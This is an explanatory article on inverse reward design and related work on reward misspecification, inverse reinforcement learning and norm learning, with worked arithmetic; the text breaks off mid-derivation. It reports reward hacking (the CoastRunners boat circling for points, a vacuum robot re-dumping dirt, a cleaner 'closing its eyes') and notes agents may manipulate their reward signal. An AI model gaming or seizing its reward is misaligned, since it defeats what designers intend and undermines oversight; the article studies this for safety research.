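# Inverse reward design: inferring what a designer wants from the reward they wrote

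## Why a written reward can differ from what its designer wants

Inverse reward design is a method for inferring what the designer of an artificial agent wants from the goal the designer wrote down. This goal is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to what the agent does, and the agent picks the behaviour that earns the highest total. Such rules tend to work in the situations their designers had in mind but can fail badly elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting the designer wrote it for. The paper uses "robot" for any such agent, with or without a body.

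"Inverse Reward Design" uses a running example in which an engineer, Alice, builds a robot called Rob to drive to a target location. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise both and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava, which the perception system was never trained on. The system returns a meaningless classification, which makes the reward arbitrary, and Rob may drive straight into the lava. The fault is in the reward, since Rob's planning worked correctly.

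### Scoring a route

Researchers describe tasks like Rob's as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP has a set of states (say, the square Rob stands on), a set of actions (a step in one of four directions), transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r. To limit how far ahead reward counts, it also has either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. When Rob follows a policy, the sequence of states and actions he goes through is called a trajectory, written ξ. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward.

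An environment is an MDP without its reward. The training environment is the one the designer had in mind, or tested in, when writing the reward, and the test environment is the one where the robot later acts.

Designers usually pick a few features, properties that matter to the reward, rather than score every trajectory separately. They count how much of each feature a trajectory ξ accumulates, and the list of counts is φ(ξ). A linear reward multiplies each count by that feature's weight and adds the results, which gives r(ξ) = w·φ(ξ). Suppose Alice's weights are 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each dirt square, −3 for each grass square and, because she didn't think of lava, 0 for lava. A direct route crosses three dirt squares and three lava squares, while a detour crosses eight dirt squares.

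Straight route: (10 × 1) + (−1 × 3) + (−3 × 0) + (0 × 3) = 7

Detour: (10 × 1) + (−1 × 8) + (−3 × 0) + (0 × 0) = 2

Rob goes straight. If Alice would give each lava square a weight of −100, the straight route is worth −293 to her, while the detour is still worth 2. Testing Rob on lawns and paths could not have revealed that the written reward differed from what she wants, because no trajectory there crosses lava, so a weight of 0 produces the same behaviour as a weight of −100.

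### Omissions and loopholes

The reward Alice writes down and gives to Rob is the proxy reward. The true reward, also called the intended reward, is the function that would express what she wants in every environment. Inverse reward design assumes that such a function exists, but it may not always. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to examples from their earlier work of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

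Researchers commonly sort the failures of proxy rewards into two kinds, following *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). One kind is the negative side effect, in which the designer rewards the task but leaves out something else that matters, so the robot will sacrifice it for even a tiny gain on the task. Alice's lava is an example. She could easily add a penalty for lava after the accident, but she cannot list everything a designer might forget. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a set of small test environments, including one in which the agent's reward covers only reaching a goal. To measure what this reward omits, a separate performance score also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a continuous wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, because the agent cannot undo either position.

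In reward hacking, the proxy has a loophole that lets an easy course of action earn a high score while defeating the purpose of the reward. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes an often-cited case, in which an agent was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect this informal goal. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat going in circles and hitting the same green blocks over and over.

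Amodei and colleagues observe that a wrong objective leads to harm even when the agent learns perfectly from unlimited data. They attribute bad rewards to general causes rather than just to incompetent designers who should be more careful. One cause is that designers often have to base rewards on what a robot can perceive, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines aim at it.

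Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on that second cause. They argue that a designer who writes a reward by hand usually imagines a range of ordinary behaviour and finds a reward that captures the goal within that range. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated among typical human drivers. Formally, they pick a base policy to represent ordinary behaviour and require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns.

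This definition is broader than the everyday sense of "gaming". If the base policy wanders over dirt and grass and never touches lava, Alice's proxy matches her true reward on every square it visits. The two rewards are then perfectly correlated, yet the lava route earns far less true reward than the base policy, so the lava accident also counts as reward hacking. The older distinction between omission and loophole still helps describe how the designer went wrong, but a single mathematical gap between the proxy and true reward can cause both.

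### Learning a reward from behaviour

If people are poor at writing rewards, a robot might learn from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour in a known environment and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first treated the inverse problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called its central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

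Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why observed behaviour may not identify a unique reward. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Second, rescaling a reward or adding the same constant to every state leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, so an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states acts just like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, the observed behaviour may be too limited to distinguish two rewards that differ by more than rescaling or an added constant.

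Only the last of these should worry Alice much, and more evidence can remove it. Someone who watches her walk across lawns and dirt paths for a year will learn nothing about her view of lava, but may learn it quickly by watching her in a second environment that contains lava. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose the transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of environments to recover the reward as fully as possible, though few robots can choose them. Skalse and Abate show that when the learner has seen only one environment, under the standard models of behaviour, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the robot uses the learnt reward in that environment, but the reward may not carry over to a new one. The proxy Alice wrote by hand has the same weakness.

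Classic IRL also assumes that the person acts optimally, as if the robot were not there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this assumption rules out most teaching. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

### People as noisy choosers

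People also make mistakes, and a robot that takes every action as perfectly chosen will read meaning into slips. The usual remedy is a model of noisy-rational choice, which the literature also calls Boltzmann rationality. The person picks an option c from a choice set C, and better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

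The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose Alice walks to the target herself and can either cut across two grass squares or follow four squares of dirt path. With her weights of −3 for grass and −1 for dirt, the grass route has a total reward of −6 and the path has −4, so the path is better by 2. Under the model, her chance of taking the path is 50% at β = 0, about 62% at β = 0.25, 88% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 3. These probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. We therefore cannot infer both how strongly Alice dislikes grass and how careful she is from her choices alone.

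This formula has a principled justification. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the choice patterns that meet this condition, the noisy-rational one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the condition itself. It is still a crude description of real people. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data such models generate, and they doubt any model of behaviour will ever be free of error outside very narrow domains.

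The choice set, meaning the options a person could have chosen from, also has to be specified carefully. Both sides know the options when a robot asks someone to compare two trajectories, but when someone demonstrates a task, the robot has to guess what else she could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the robot to infer the wrong reward. They use the same formula for many other kinds of human behaviour, from pushing a robot's arm to switching the robot off. They also treat writing a proxy reward as a choice among all the rewards the designer could have written, and inverse reward design relies on this interpretation.

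### Updating beliefs about the reward

Given a model of how people choose, a robot can run the reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The prior, P(r), is the probability the robot assigns to a candidate reward r before it sees the choice c. P(c | r) is the probability of that choice if r were correct. The robot multiplies the two for every candidate and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rescaled products are the posterior, the probabilities the robot assigns to the candidates after it sees the choice.

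Suppose Rob is considering two candidates for Alice's reward and initially thinks them equally likely. A grass square has a reward of −3 under the first and −1, the same as dirt, under the second. He sees her take the dirt path. At β = 1, the model gives that choice a probability of 88% under the first candidate and 12% under the second, where the path is the worse option by 2. Rob's belief that Alice dislikes grass therefore rises from 50% to 88%, and a second such choice would raise it to 98%. If he thought her less reliable, with β = 0.25, the first choice would raise it only to 62%.

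Neither route contains lava, so the probability of Alice's choice is the same whatever weight a candidate reward gives lava. Bayes' rule therefore leaves Rob's belief about lava the same as his prior. A robot that keeps track of this uncertainty has a reason to be cautious when it encounters lava, which it would lose if it kept only its single best guess.

### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the task

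Alice made her mistake because she didn't foresee that the environment would contain lava. Her reward suits the terrain she had in mind, and she would have corrected it immediately if she had seen a map with lava on it.

A designer can also know the whole map but misunderstand how the task works. Suppose the dirt path crosses a stream by a footbridge, which Alice believes can hold Rob. She knows about the flower bed further along the bank, but she gives it only a small penalty because she thinks Rob will always take the bridge, which is faster. The bridge is actually too weak. Rob's model of the task accounts for this, so he takes the next fastest route, through the flowers. Alice's reward includes every feature she cares about, but its weights are wrong because the transition probabilities she assumed differ from the real ones.

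Results about IRL suggest that errors of this sort are serious. Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild mistake in the transition probabilities an IRL method assumes can produce very large errors in the reward it infers. Their theorems concern observed behaviour, whereas Alice wrote her reward down, but working out what she meant poses a similar problem because it requires knowing what behaviour she expected the reward to produce. In the lava case, Rob only needs to know which environment she was writing for. In the bridge case, he also needs to know what she believed would happen when he drove onto the bridge, which he can't learn from a map of the terrain.

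## The 2015 proposal to learn values from behaviour, and the 2017 objection

Because good rewards are hard to write, some researchers have suggested that robots should learn human values by watching people. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) suggested this in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research that could help keep AI beneficial. The survey was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. In 2017 three researchers at Tufts University replied that learning from behaviour is not enough to make a robot act ethically. Parts of their reply also apply to rewards that designers write by hand.

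### Verification and validity

Russell and colleagues distinguish verification from validity. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns whether a system that meets its formal requirements could still behave in unwanted ways ("Did I build the right system?").

A verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For Rob, φ might be that the ground is firm and consists only of grass and dirt, and ψ that he completes the route with the highest written reward.

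An agent with such a proof can still fail to be beneficial in two ways. The first is that φ is false and the behaviour violates ψ, as when part of the path has washed away and Rob gets stuck. The second is that the behaviour satisfies ψ but people find it highly undesirable, as in Rob's lava accident, where his route did have the highest written reward. Sometimes this second failure happens only because φ is false.

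But ψ itself can also be wrong. Russell and colleagues take an example from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. The robot dumps the dirt, cleans it up and dumps it again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

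### Learning values while the system runs

In the long-term part of their survey, Russell and colleagues consider agents that act powerfully and independently across many domains, and they doubt that anyone could write down human preferences for them. Their example is a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, covering an entire body of law. Even a literal version was far beyond anyone's abilities at the time, and it would have worked badly because lawmakers write for people, who apply the law case by case and presumably already have the background values that a machine may lack. In reinforcement learning, a sophisticated agent may instead try to manipulate its reward signal or control it directly, a problem they compare to Goodhart's law.

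They therefore want research on systems that can acquire values while running. In one sentence, they say IRL "may offer a viable approach", and they also mention alternatives, including methods inspired by how humans acquire ethical values. They suggest IRL as a research direction and don't claim that it would solve the problem.

Russell (2017) gave observed behaviour a more central role. He proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values as fully as possible, and that the robot should start out uncertain what those values are. He held that human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

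### What behaviour leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that people judge an action by much more than what they can see, including intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals. Their example is someone opening the valve on a fire hydrant. Her intention affects how others interpret what she does and which consequences they attribute to her. Her reasons may be as narrow as getting water out of the hydrant or as broad as saving a house. Norms, the ways a society expects its members to act, can conflict, as when putting out a fire breaks emergency limits on water use in a drought. Counterfactuals concern what else she could have done and whether she would have acted differently in ordinary circumstances.

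A robot that sees only behaviour may struggle to recover any of this. One person may respond to a patient in pain by calling a nurse and another by rushing over to hold the patient's hand, but both follow the norm of attending to someone in pain. Conversely, a robot could learn to stand in a queue without being able to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work.

Arnold and colleagues also say that IRL provides no values or rules that people can inspect and change, which goes too far because IRL outputs a reward function. If Rob infers a weight of −3 for grass, Alice can read the number and change it to −5, although a reward stored in a large neural network would be much harder to edit. The weight does not include her reason, however. She might dislike tracks on the lawn, or her neighbour might complain about the noise, and Rob would need to know which reason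 applies to decide what to do if the neighbour moves away.

### The shoplifting example

A system that learns values from behaviour also learns from bad behaviour. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with ShopWorld, an imaginary shop that sells one trinket, which costs 30 and is worth 60 to the agent. The agent can buy the trinket, leave without it or steal it. If it steals, it is caught with probability p and loses 100. Each step in the shop also carries a negligible penalty of 0.1.

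Buying: 60 − 30 = 30

Stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing is worthwhile when p is below 0.3, assuming the thief keeps the trinket even when caught, as the rules of the example imply. If the shop took it back, stealing would be worth 60 − 160p and the threshold would fall to about 0.19.

So the agent will steal in a shop that catches one thief in ten. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a robot using IRL on this agent would also learn to shoplift. They offer ShopWorld as an illustration and report no experiment with it.

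Carefully choosing the people a robot watches would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the robot watches the same agent in a shop that catches half of all thieves. Stealing is now worth 10 and buying is still worth 30, so the agent pays. An honest customer who would never steal also pays, so the robot cannot tell the two apart. Even though every demonstration it saw was legal, the robot may infer that theft is bad only because of the 100-point punishment, and start stealing when it moves to a shop with no guards.

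This is a sharper version of another point from Arnold and colleagues, that an IRL agent cannot control which situations it observes. People have norms partly so that nobody has to try the forbidden actions. A robot should not need to see a stabbing, or attempt one, to learn that stabbing people is wrong.

### Norms that depend on the past

Their most technical objection concerns norms that depend on what happened earlier. Their example is an abstract task with three states, but a delivery robot would face the same difficulty. Suppose the robot carries parcels from a depot to a house and passes a crossroads each way. At the crossroads, it should continue to the house if it came from the depot and return to the depot if it came from the house. If the state records only the robot's current location, the correct turn alternates from one visit to the next even though the state is the same.

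No reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state can make the correct behaviour strictly better than every alternative. For any such reward, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state. A robot following that policy always turns the same way at the crossroads, so it keeps returning to the house or keeps returning to the depot. If the reward is zero everywhere, the correct behaviour is optimal, but so is every other policy.

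Arnold and colleagues estimate that a policy without memory breaks the norms half the time, but that is the lowest rate it can achieve. Suppose the robot turns towards the house with probability x on each visit. In the long run, it also arrives from the house on a fraction x of its visits. It makes a mistake whenever it turns back the way it came, so its error rate is x² + (1 − x)². This is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals 50%. A robot that always turns the same way is wrong on nearly every visit.

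Adding the robot's last stop to the state would fix the problem. Arnold and colleagues accept this but point out that some process other than IRL has to decide which parts of the past to record. If the state recorded everything, the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from what it had seen.

### Writing the norms down

Arnold and colleagues prefer a hybrid design. The robot stores norms as logical statements and maximises reward only among the actions that satisfy those norms as far as possible. A simple norm states what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden under a given condition. For norms that extend over time, the design uses temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". They think people could teach a robot norms in ordinary language and the robot could infer others from behaviour, so engineers wouldn't have to code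 all of morality by hand.

To deter stealing in ShopWorld, a designer could subtract a penalty c whenever the robot leaves without paying, whether or not anyone notices. With no guards, stealing is worth 60 − c and buying is worth 30, so c has to exceed 30. If the price rises to 50, c has to exceed 50. A rule against leaving with unpaid goods works at any price. An enormous penalty would have almost the same effect as the rule, and designers can also combine the two. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) describes a system that automatically turns explicit norms into rewards for a learning agent.

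### Testing norms against rewards

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compared IRL with norm inference, which searches for a logical formula to explain observed behaviour. The method favours short formulas that the observed behaviour satisfies much better than random behaviour would. It measures a violation by the fewest time steps that must be deleted for the rest of the sequence to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less.

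They tested IRL on a simulated care robot that should give care only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. The state records any signal at that step and whether the robot gave care at the previous one. In each of 500 trials, IRL received 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. The resulting policy took the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in every trial, while choosing at random would be wrong about half the time.

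Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to the norm's dependence on the past. However, the robot can solve the task they describe without extra memory. It can follow a signal if there is one and otherwise repeat its previous action, which the state already records. A reward of 1 for every action that fits this rule would make the rule optimal.

The failure more likely came from the form of reward they allowed. They gave IRL one feature for each of the six states, so the reward could depend on the state but not on the action taken in it. The patient's signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, and the robot's action determines only whether the next state records care. The best action under such a reward is therefore the same in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time, which fits the results. The 2017 example does not have this weakness,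 because its states do not record the robot's last action.

The researchers also tested norm inference on agents that were following a reward. They gave each square of a 4×4 grid a random reward, and in many of the 50 trials the inferred norms led to nearly as much reward as the demonstrator received. But they report no run of norm inference on the care task, where they expected the complexity of the norm to make the search slow. Their results therefore show that IRL failed on the care task, but not whether norm inference would succeed.

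Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler kind of norm. The robot treats an action as obligatory in a state if every demonstrator who reached that state took it. If demonstrators took different actions, the robot treats all of them as permitted, and it treats anything it has not seen as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket where the robot had to find the shopping baskets, these norms allowed only one action in 278 of 349 usable locations. The robot completed the task almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms, while an IRL method took about 50 hours to train on the same task.

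Scheutz and Little acknowledge that some of these "obligations" may just be good ways to do the task. If everyone takes the shortest route to the baskets, for example, the robot will conclude that the shortest route is compulsory. The demonstrator was an artificial agent that they had trained with a penalty of 50 for each norm violation, so they had already written the norms into a reward before the robot could learn them from behaviour. The guarantee also depends on a simulation in which every action has its intended effect.

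Explicit rules can also be too literal. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that a rigid interpretation of a norm often misses its spirit, and that robots will need common-sense inference as well as learning from data to understand it. A robot that strictly obeys a ban on leaving with unpaid goods would refuse to take a bandage to someone bleeding outside the shop. Russell and colleagues had raised much the same concern about a literal version of the law.

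### Which objections apply to written rewards

The problem of norms that depend on the past applies to any reward based only on the current state, whether a robot infers it or a designer writes it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that such rewards cannot express some tasks. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. If a reward makes going north everywhere and going east everywhere both optimal, then both actions are optimal in every square, so zigzagging between north and east is optimal too.

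Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So there might be no single true reward for Alice's task, even if she could write a perfect reward for each map.

Bad demonstrations, by contrast, are mainly a problem for learning from behaviour. Alice can write a reward that penalises theft without seeing a theft, and it need not depend on how her neighbours behave. It can also cover situations that people avoid, if she thinks of them.

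She may not think of them, though. The ShopWorld agent steals because its written reward punishes getting caught rather than stealing. A designer who tested that reward in a well-guarded shop would see the agent pay every time and might consider the reward finished. Inverse reward design addresses such mistakes by applying the same kind of inference as IRL to the written reward. It does not by itself supply the reasons behind a reward, since a −3 for grass comes without a reason whether it is handwritten or inferred.

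### How defenders of reward learning can respond

A defender can reply that rewards don't have to depend only on the current state. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that keeps track of what has happened so far, so the same event can earn different rewards at different times. The delivery robot would need only two machine states, one for "last at the depot" and one for "last at the house". Combining the machine with the original task produces an ordinary MDP, so the usual methods apply.

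Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from behaviour. They start with a random machine, repeatedly change parts of it and look for the version that best explains the demonstrations. In one test, an agent has to take coffee to an office without running into decorations. The demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.55 per episode and the learner earned 0.68, because the demonstrator made random errors that the learner did not copy.

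This answers much of the objection about history, since the method infers which events to remember. It still needs a list of events that might matter, the possible reward values and the number of machine states. The later paper *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the need for the list of events and lets the learner request longer demonstrations where it needs them. The two sides have also moved closer together. A reward machine is a kind of finite automaton, and Arnold and colleagues had themselves suggested that robots could learn norms as finite automata. Scheutz and Little accept that reward machines can represent some norms that depend on the past.

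The objection about thieves assumes that the robot adopts the thief's goals as its own. In Russell's version the robot is meant to help people, so it learns that coffee matters to the person it watches and, as the Future of Life Institute puts it, "not to itself". This removes the worry that the robot would simply imitate the thief, but a robot that served only the thief might still steal for him. To avoid that, it would also have to give weight to the shopkeeper's preferences, and applying IRL to the thief's behaviour does not determine how much weight to give them.

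Uncertainty about what the customers value helps the robot handle the misleading demonstrations from the guarded shop. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the customers it saw are indifferent to theft or that they would count any theft as a loss of 200. In a shop with no guards, stealing then has an expected value of 60 − (0.5 × 200) = −40, while buying is still worth 30, so the robot pays. It would steal only if it thought the probability that the customers are honest was below 15%. This works only if the designer included honest customers among the possibilities the robot considers.

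The robot in cooperative IRL also has an incentive to ask questions first, as Russell (2017) notes in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*. In later slides, Russell adds that the best strategies include deferring to the human and asking permission. Arnold and colleagues had complained that people cannot easily retrain an IRL system through dialogue. A robot that treats answers as evidence partly answers this complaint. It would learn that it must not take the trinket, but it might still be unable to explain why to the shopkeeper.

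A robot with an explicit norm could cite it, but building such a robot is not straightforward either, because Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, found no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

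## Inverse reward design: the written reward as evidence

Alice's reward is a good guide to what she wants on lawns and dirt paths, but not on lava. In inverse reward design (IRD), Rob therefore infers which true rewards could have led her to write it for lawns and paths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base this inference on a model of how designers choose rewards.

### The reward design problem

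Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied how to choose a reward for an artificial agent. The designer has a fitness function, which scores how well the agent does, and a range of environments the agent might face. The designer picks the agent's reward from a set of options. If the agent has limited abilities, a different reward can work better than the fitness function itself. For example, a robot that plans only two steps ahead may never find a distant target if it gets a reward only on arrival. It may do much better if it also gets a small reward for each step closer.

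Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow this setting but assume that the designer is the one with limited abilities. Rob plans well, and the proxy differs from the true reward because Alice makes mistakes. Their reward design problem has four parts:

- r*, the true reward
- M̃, the training environment
- R̃, the set of proxy rewards Alice could write
- π(ξ | r̃, M̃), the agent model, which gives the probability that a robot with proxy r̃ will follow trajectory ξ in M̃

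Alice tries to pick a proxy r̃ from R̃ that makes the robot earn a high true reward in M̃. The proxy doesn't have to resemble r*, as long as it produces good behaviour there.

### Working backwards from the proxy

In the inverse problem, Rob knows which proxy Alice wrote, as well as M̃, R̃ and the agent model. Alice therefore has to give him both the reward and the environment she wrote it for. Rob doesn't know r*, but he has a set R of candidates for it. He tries to recover r*, which in practice means assigning a probability to each candidate.

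The set R of rewards Alice might want can differ from the set R̃ of rewards she could have written. If Rob's perception system has no category for lava, Alice cannot write a penalty for it, but she may still want Rob to avoid it.

The central assumption of IRD is that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward it earns in the training environment. For linear rewards, this gives the following likelihood:

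P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ denotes the weights of the proxy reward Alice writes, and w* denotes the weights of her true reward. φ̃ denotes the average feature counts the robot would accumulate in M̃ if it planned with w̃, so w*·φ̃ is the average true reward it would earn in training. β measures how well Alice designs rewards. The ∝ sign means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all proxies in R̃.

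This is the noisy-rational formula again, with proxies as the options. It simplifies by treating Alice's mistakes as random. A designer can also make systematic mistakes, such as consistently forgetting rare hazards, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such biases to future work.

The paper also models the robot as noisily rational, using the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories, π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). Alice therefore expects the robot to usually follow a good route, but not always. IRD does not require this assumption, because its definition allows any agent model. The example below uses a robot that always takes the best route.

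### An example with three candidates

Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target. One crosses two dirt squares and two grass squares, and the other follows five dirt squares. Both routes reach the target, so we can leave its reward out of the comparison. Rob considers three candidates for Alice's true weights on dirt, grass and lava:

- A: (−1, −3, −8), so she dislikes grass and lava
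- B: (−1, −3, 0), so she dislikes grass but doesn't mind lava
- C: (−1, 0, 0), so she minds neither

Rob initially thinks the three are equally likely, and β is 1. Alice could have written B or C as her proxy, and she wrote B.

Rob first works out what each proxy would make him do in training.

Under proxy B, the grass route scores (2 × −1) + (2 × −3) = −8 and the dirt route scores 5 × −1 = −5, so he takes the dirt route.

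With proxy C: the grass route scores 2 × −1 = −2 and the dirt route scores −5, so he takes the grass route.

He then calculates the true reward each of these routes would earn under each candidate. If A is correct, for instance, writing B earns −5 and writing C earns −8, so the probability that Alice writes B is exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−8)), or about 0.953. Because the prior is uniform, Rob gets the posterior by taking the probability that Alice writes B under each candidate and dividing it by the sum of all three, which is 1.953.

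| Candidate | True reward if Alice writes B | True reward if Alice writes C | Probability that she writes B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (−1, −3, −8) | −5 | −8 | 0.953 | 0.488 |
| B (−1, −3, 0) | −5 | −8 | 0.953 | 0.488 |
| C (−1, 0, 0) | −5 | −2 | 0.047 | 0.024 |

Rob is now almost sure that Alice dislikes grass, because C has fallen from 33% to 2.4%. He has learnt nothing about lava. A and B are still equally likely, even though Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0.

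Trusting Alice more, by raising β, would not help Rob work out whether she wants him to avoid lava. The probability of C falls from 10% at β = 0.5 to about 0.1% at β = 2, but A and B are equally likely at every β, because even a perfect designer could have written B for a lava-free environment while wanting Rob to avoid lava. Using the paper's noisy robot instead of an optimal one also changes little. The probability of C is then 3.2%, and A and B remain equally likely.

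Rob's conclusion about lava therefore depends entirely on his prior. If his list had contained only B and C, he would be certain that lava is harmless. A second reviewer asked what to do about the prior, but the paper has no general method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that IRD cannot be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

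Leaving out the true reward by accident is easy, because the paper considers only linear rewards. If Rob described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a related result for robots that follow a person's orders. If the robot's model of the person's preferences omits something the person cares about, the robot may keep choosing worse actions than it could, however long it learns.

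### Why the calculation is hard

The general formula for the posterior is:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃′) dw̃′

Here w is a candidate for the true weights and P(w) is its prior probability. The integral runs over every proxy w̃′ Alice could have written, and φ̃′ is the feature counts that w̃′ would produce in training. With a finite list of proxies, the integral becomes a sum. Dividing by the normalising constant Z̃(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to 1.

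In the example, everything Rob learnt came from this constant. The dirt route is worth −5 under all three candidates, so exp(β w·φ̃) is the same for each. Z̃(w) is about 0.007 for A and B but 0.142 for C. If Alice's true reward were C, she could have written a proxy that earned −2 instead of −5, so her choice of proxy counts against C.

The integral over proxies, Z̃(w), is easy to confuse with the normalising constant in Bayes' rule, which adds up the probability of the evidence over all the candidate true rewards. The reviewer who asked about the prior mistook the first for the second and feared "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper", but raised the score after the authors explained. An algorithm that only compares candidates can ignore the constant in Bayes' rule because it is the same for every candidate (about 0.65 in the example), but it has to keep Z̃(w), which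 differs from one candidate to the next and so doesn't cancel.

Statisticians call a problem doubly intractable when both constants are infeasible to compute. In IRD, Rob has to solve a planning problem for each term of Z̃(w) to find out what that term's proxy would make him do. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are ten billion proxies, and if the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many.

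Learning rewards from behaviour has the same difficulty. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey point out that the robot has to consider every trajectory the person could have shown it as well as every reward she could have in mind. They sort earlier researchers' approximations into three classes.

### Sampling the proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample of N of them:

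Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φ_i)

The sum runs over the sampled proxies, and φ_i stands for the feature counts that the i-th proxy produces in training. The first term adds the candidate w itself as one more proxy, and φ_w stands for the feature counts a robot would accumulate by planning with w. "Inverse Reward Design" includes this term because it was found to help in practice.

The three candidates show why the extra term might help. Suppose Rob's sample contains only B. Without the extra term, Ẑ(w) equals exp(β w·φ̃) for every candidate, so the two cancel and the posterior remains at one third each. With the extra term, Rob also compares the dirt route with the route that each candidate would produce. For C that is the grass route, which is worth −2, so the probability of C falls to 4.5%, fairly close to the exact answer of 2.4%.

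The first term of this formula differs between versions of the paper, which matters to anyone implementing it. The conference proceedings version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has exp(w·φ_w), without β, while another version includes β. The version with β must be correct, because the candidate joins the sum as one more proxy and β multiplies the reward of every other proxy. The two versions agree only when β is 1 or w·φ_w is 0. A first term of w·φ_w with no exponential would also be a misprint. In the example, it would equal −5 for A, which would make the normalising constant negative and give A a negative probability.

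### Pretending that the designer gave demonstrations

The second approximation replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

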